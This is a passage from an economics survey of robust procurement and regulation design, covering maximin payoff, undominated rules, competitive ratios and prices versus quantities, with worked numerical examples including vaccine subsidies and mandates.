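Mishra and colleagues put the limit on payoff instead of regret. Their buyer accepts only contracts whose worst-case expected payoff is as high as possible, then chooses among them using a conjecture about the good's value and the supplier's cost. The limit may come from a higher authority that doesn't trust the conjecture. Oil and gas companies, for example, often require projects to stay viable at conservative prices.

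If only the supplier's cost is uncertain, the optimal contract is usually Baron and Myerson's with a minimum quantity added. Every supplier must deliver at least the quantity that would be efficient at the highest possible cost.

Suppose the cost per unit is between 0.2 and 0.5, and all these costs are equally likely under the conjecture. The value of one more unit is 1 − q when the buyer already has q. Under Baron and Myerson's contract, the buyer gets 0.8 units from the lowest-cost supplier and only 0.2 from the highest-cost one. The efficient quantity at a cost of 0.5 is 0.5, so under the new contract the buyer gets 0.5 units from every supplier whose cost is above 0.35.

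| Contract | Expected payoff if the conjecture is right | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Baron and Myerson | 0.1400 | 0.0800 |
| The same with a minimum of 0.5 | 0.1325 | 0.1250 |
| 0.5 units from everyone for 0.25 | 0.1250 | 0.1250 |

The minimum quantity lowers the expected payoff by about 5% and raises the guarantee by more than half. The single offer in the last row has the same guarantee as the contract with the minimum, but it does worse when the supplier's cost is low and never does better. *Robust Procurement Design*, an earlier version of Mishra, Patil and Pavan (2026), notes that some US defense contracts combine a guaranteed minimum order with incentive fees, and that governments guarantee minimum purchases of some medical products, including vaccines.

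When the value of the good is also uncertain, the buyer may have to purchase less from suppliers with intermediate costs, in case the good is worth less than expected. If the good is sold on a market, regulating the price avoids these cuts because sales then adjust to demand. A Bayesian who trusted the conjecture would always prefer price regulation. Here price and quantity regulation give the same guarantee, but price regulation can lead to too many purchases from high-cost suppliers, because the price can't exceed the highest possible cost. Quantity regulation does better when the markups in Baron and Myerson's contract are large compared with the uncertainty about demand, and price regulation does better when they are small.

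The buyer needs a conjecture, the lowest possible demand, and the highest possible cost. The guarantee depends heavily on the highest possible cost. In the example, the highest-cost supplier is paid exactly its cost, so a supplier with a cost of 0.51 would refuse and the buyer would get nothing. A less strict buyer can accept any contract that secures some fraction of the best guarantee.

### Rules that no other rule beats everywhere

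A weaker requirement, which uses no probabilities, is that the rule be *undominated*, meaning that no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one.

In the price-cap example, requiring a rule to be undominated excludes only a cap of 1, which leaves consumers nothing whatever the firm's cost. The requirement restricts richer rules more. Mishra and Patil (2025), in *Undominated monopoly regulation*, consider a regulator who knows demand and the firm's fixed cost, but only the range of its marginal cost. Under every undominated rule, the firm never produces more than the efficient quantity. If it operates at all, it produces at least the quantity at which consumers' surplus without any subsidy or tax would equal the fixed cost.

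Even the efficient rule is dominated if the regulator values profit less than consumers' surplus. In the procurement example, buying the efficient quantity from every supplier leaves the buyer with 0.125 whatever the cost, because suppliers keep the entire gain from lower costs. Suppose the buyer cuts each quantity halfway toward 0.5. The buyer loses little by giving up the last units, which were worth little more than they cost, and saves more than that by paying less profit to low-cost suppliers. The buyer's payoff rises to 0.136 at a cost of 0.2 and stays at 0.125 at a cost of 0.5.

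Mishra and Patil also prove that almost every undominated rule is optimal for some prior. A regulator who meets the requirement therefore hasn't overlooked a plainly better rule, but still has many rules to choose from. The requirement also helps with sets of priors. If one prior in the set makes high costs more likely than any other, the rule with the best worst-case expected payoff is the Bayesian rule for that prior. That is why maximizing the smaller expected payoff led to the cap for c^3.

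### Ratios instead of differences

Bergemann and colleagues divide the payoff by the informed optimum instead of subtracting it. They choose the rule for which

the smallest u(x, s) / B(s) over all states

is largest, which they call the *competitive ratio*. Ratios and differences can rank rules in opposite orders.

| | Large market (best attainable: 100) | Small market (best attainable: 10) | Maximum regret | Smallest ratio |
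|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 50 | 9 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Rule B | 80 | 2 | 20 | 0.2 |

Minimax regret selects rule B because rule B loses little in the small market in absolute terms, but the competitive ratio selects rule A because rule B wastes 80% of that market. The two criteria also disagree about the price cap if costs can't exceed 0.8. Any cap below 0.8 might keep out a firm, which makes the ratio zero even if only 0.2 of surplus is lost. The competitive ratio therefore selects 0.8, while minimax regret selects 0.5.

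Bergemann and colleagues prefer the ratio for procurement because one agency often needs a single policy for purchases of very different sizes. Their rule pays the supplier a fixed share of the buyer's value. If q units are worth q^σ/σ to the buyer and cost the supplier c each, the best share is σ, which guarantees the buyer a fraction σ^(σ/(1 − σ)) of the largest possible surplus. With σ = 1/2, the buyer pays half of the value and gets half of that surplus at any unit cost. The largest possible surplus is 1/c, so the regret is 1/(2c), which grows without limit as the unit cost approaches zero.

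The buyer only needs to know how demand responds to price. If unit costs may also rise with output, the best share and the guarantee are both 41% when σ = 1/2. The guarantee shrinks toward zero as demand becomes more responsive to price and σ approaches 1. The simple rule also buys too little. Pavan's lecture slides, *Robust Contract Design*, show that when unit costs are constant, the rule buys the same fraction of the efficient quantity at every cost. That fraction is a quarter when σ = 1/2.

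A Bayesian with a correct prior would do better than the 41% rule, but the rule always gets at least 41% of the Bayesian optimum's expected payoff, since the Bayesian can't get more than the whole surplus. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a buyer who has a prior and uses it only to choose the best share gets at least 46%. These are worst cases, and the loss can be smaller. If unit costs are constant and follow F(c) = c², paying half the value has an expected payoff of 1, against 1.33 for the Bayesian optimum and 2 for a fully informed buyer.

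A formula from *Robust Auction Design with Support Information* connects the ratio to the other criteria. The regulator chooses the policy for which

the smallest u(x, s) − λB(s) over all states

is largest. Setting λ to 0 gives maximin payoff, and setting it to 1 gives minimax regret. The competitive ratio is the value of λ at which the best achievable result is exactly zero.

*The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes, 2024) measures how badly a rule designed for one criterion can do on another. The authors studied a seller who knows the highest value a buyer could have and the average value. In the worst cases they tested, the minimax-regret pricing rule got only 45% of the best worst-case revenue and 44% of the best ratio. A compromise rule always achieved at least 92% of the best on all three criteria. When the seller knew the median instead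 of the average, this figure fell to 61%.

### Prices or quantities when side effects are unknown

Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, studies a product that affects people other than its user, such as a vaccine. The regulator knows how much people want the product and the average benefit to others, but not whose use benefits others most. It can choose any schedule of prices, and it maximizes the total benefit in the worst case:

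the smallest average of (own value − cost + benefit to others) × quantity,

taken over every pattern of benefits with the known average. The set of possible states is therefore limited by facts about the distribution, without a full prior.

Suppose a vaccine costs $20 a dose. A third of people value it at $30, a third at $15 and a third at $5, and a dose benefits others by $12 on average. With a $12 subsidy, the first two groups get vaccinated.

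| Guaranteed net benefit per person | Nothing known about who benefits others most | Keener people benefit others at least as much |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | $3.33 | $7.33 |
| $12 subsidy | $1.67 | $9.67 |
| Mandate | $8.67 | $8.67 |

If nothing is known, the benefit to others might come entirely from vaccinating the third group, in which case a mandate secures all of it and the subsidy none. If vaccinating keener people is known to benefit others at least as much as vaccinating less keen people, the worst case is that each person's vaccination benefits others by $12. The subsidy is then best because vaccinating the third group isn't worth the cost.

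Kang proves that this pattern is general. If the regulator doesn't know who benefits others most, or knows that keener people benefit others less, the best policy is a minimum quantity, which may be so low that it changes nothing. For a harmful product, it is a maximum quantity. If keener people benefit others more, a uniform subsidy equal to the average benefit is best. The mandate's guarantee can mean giving up a large gain. If only the keenest third benefit others, not intervening would yield $15.33 per person, almost twice as much as the mandate.
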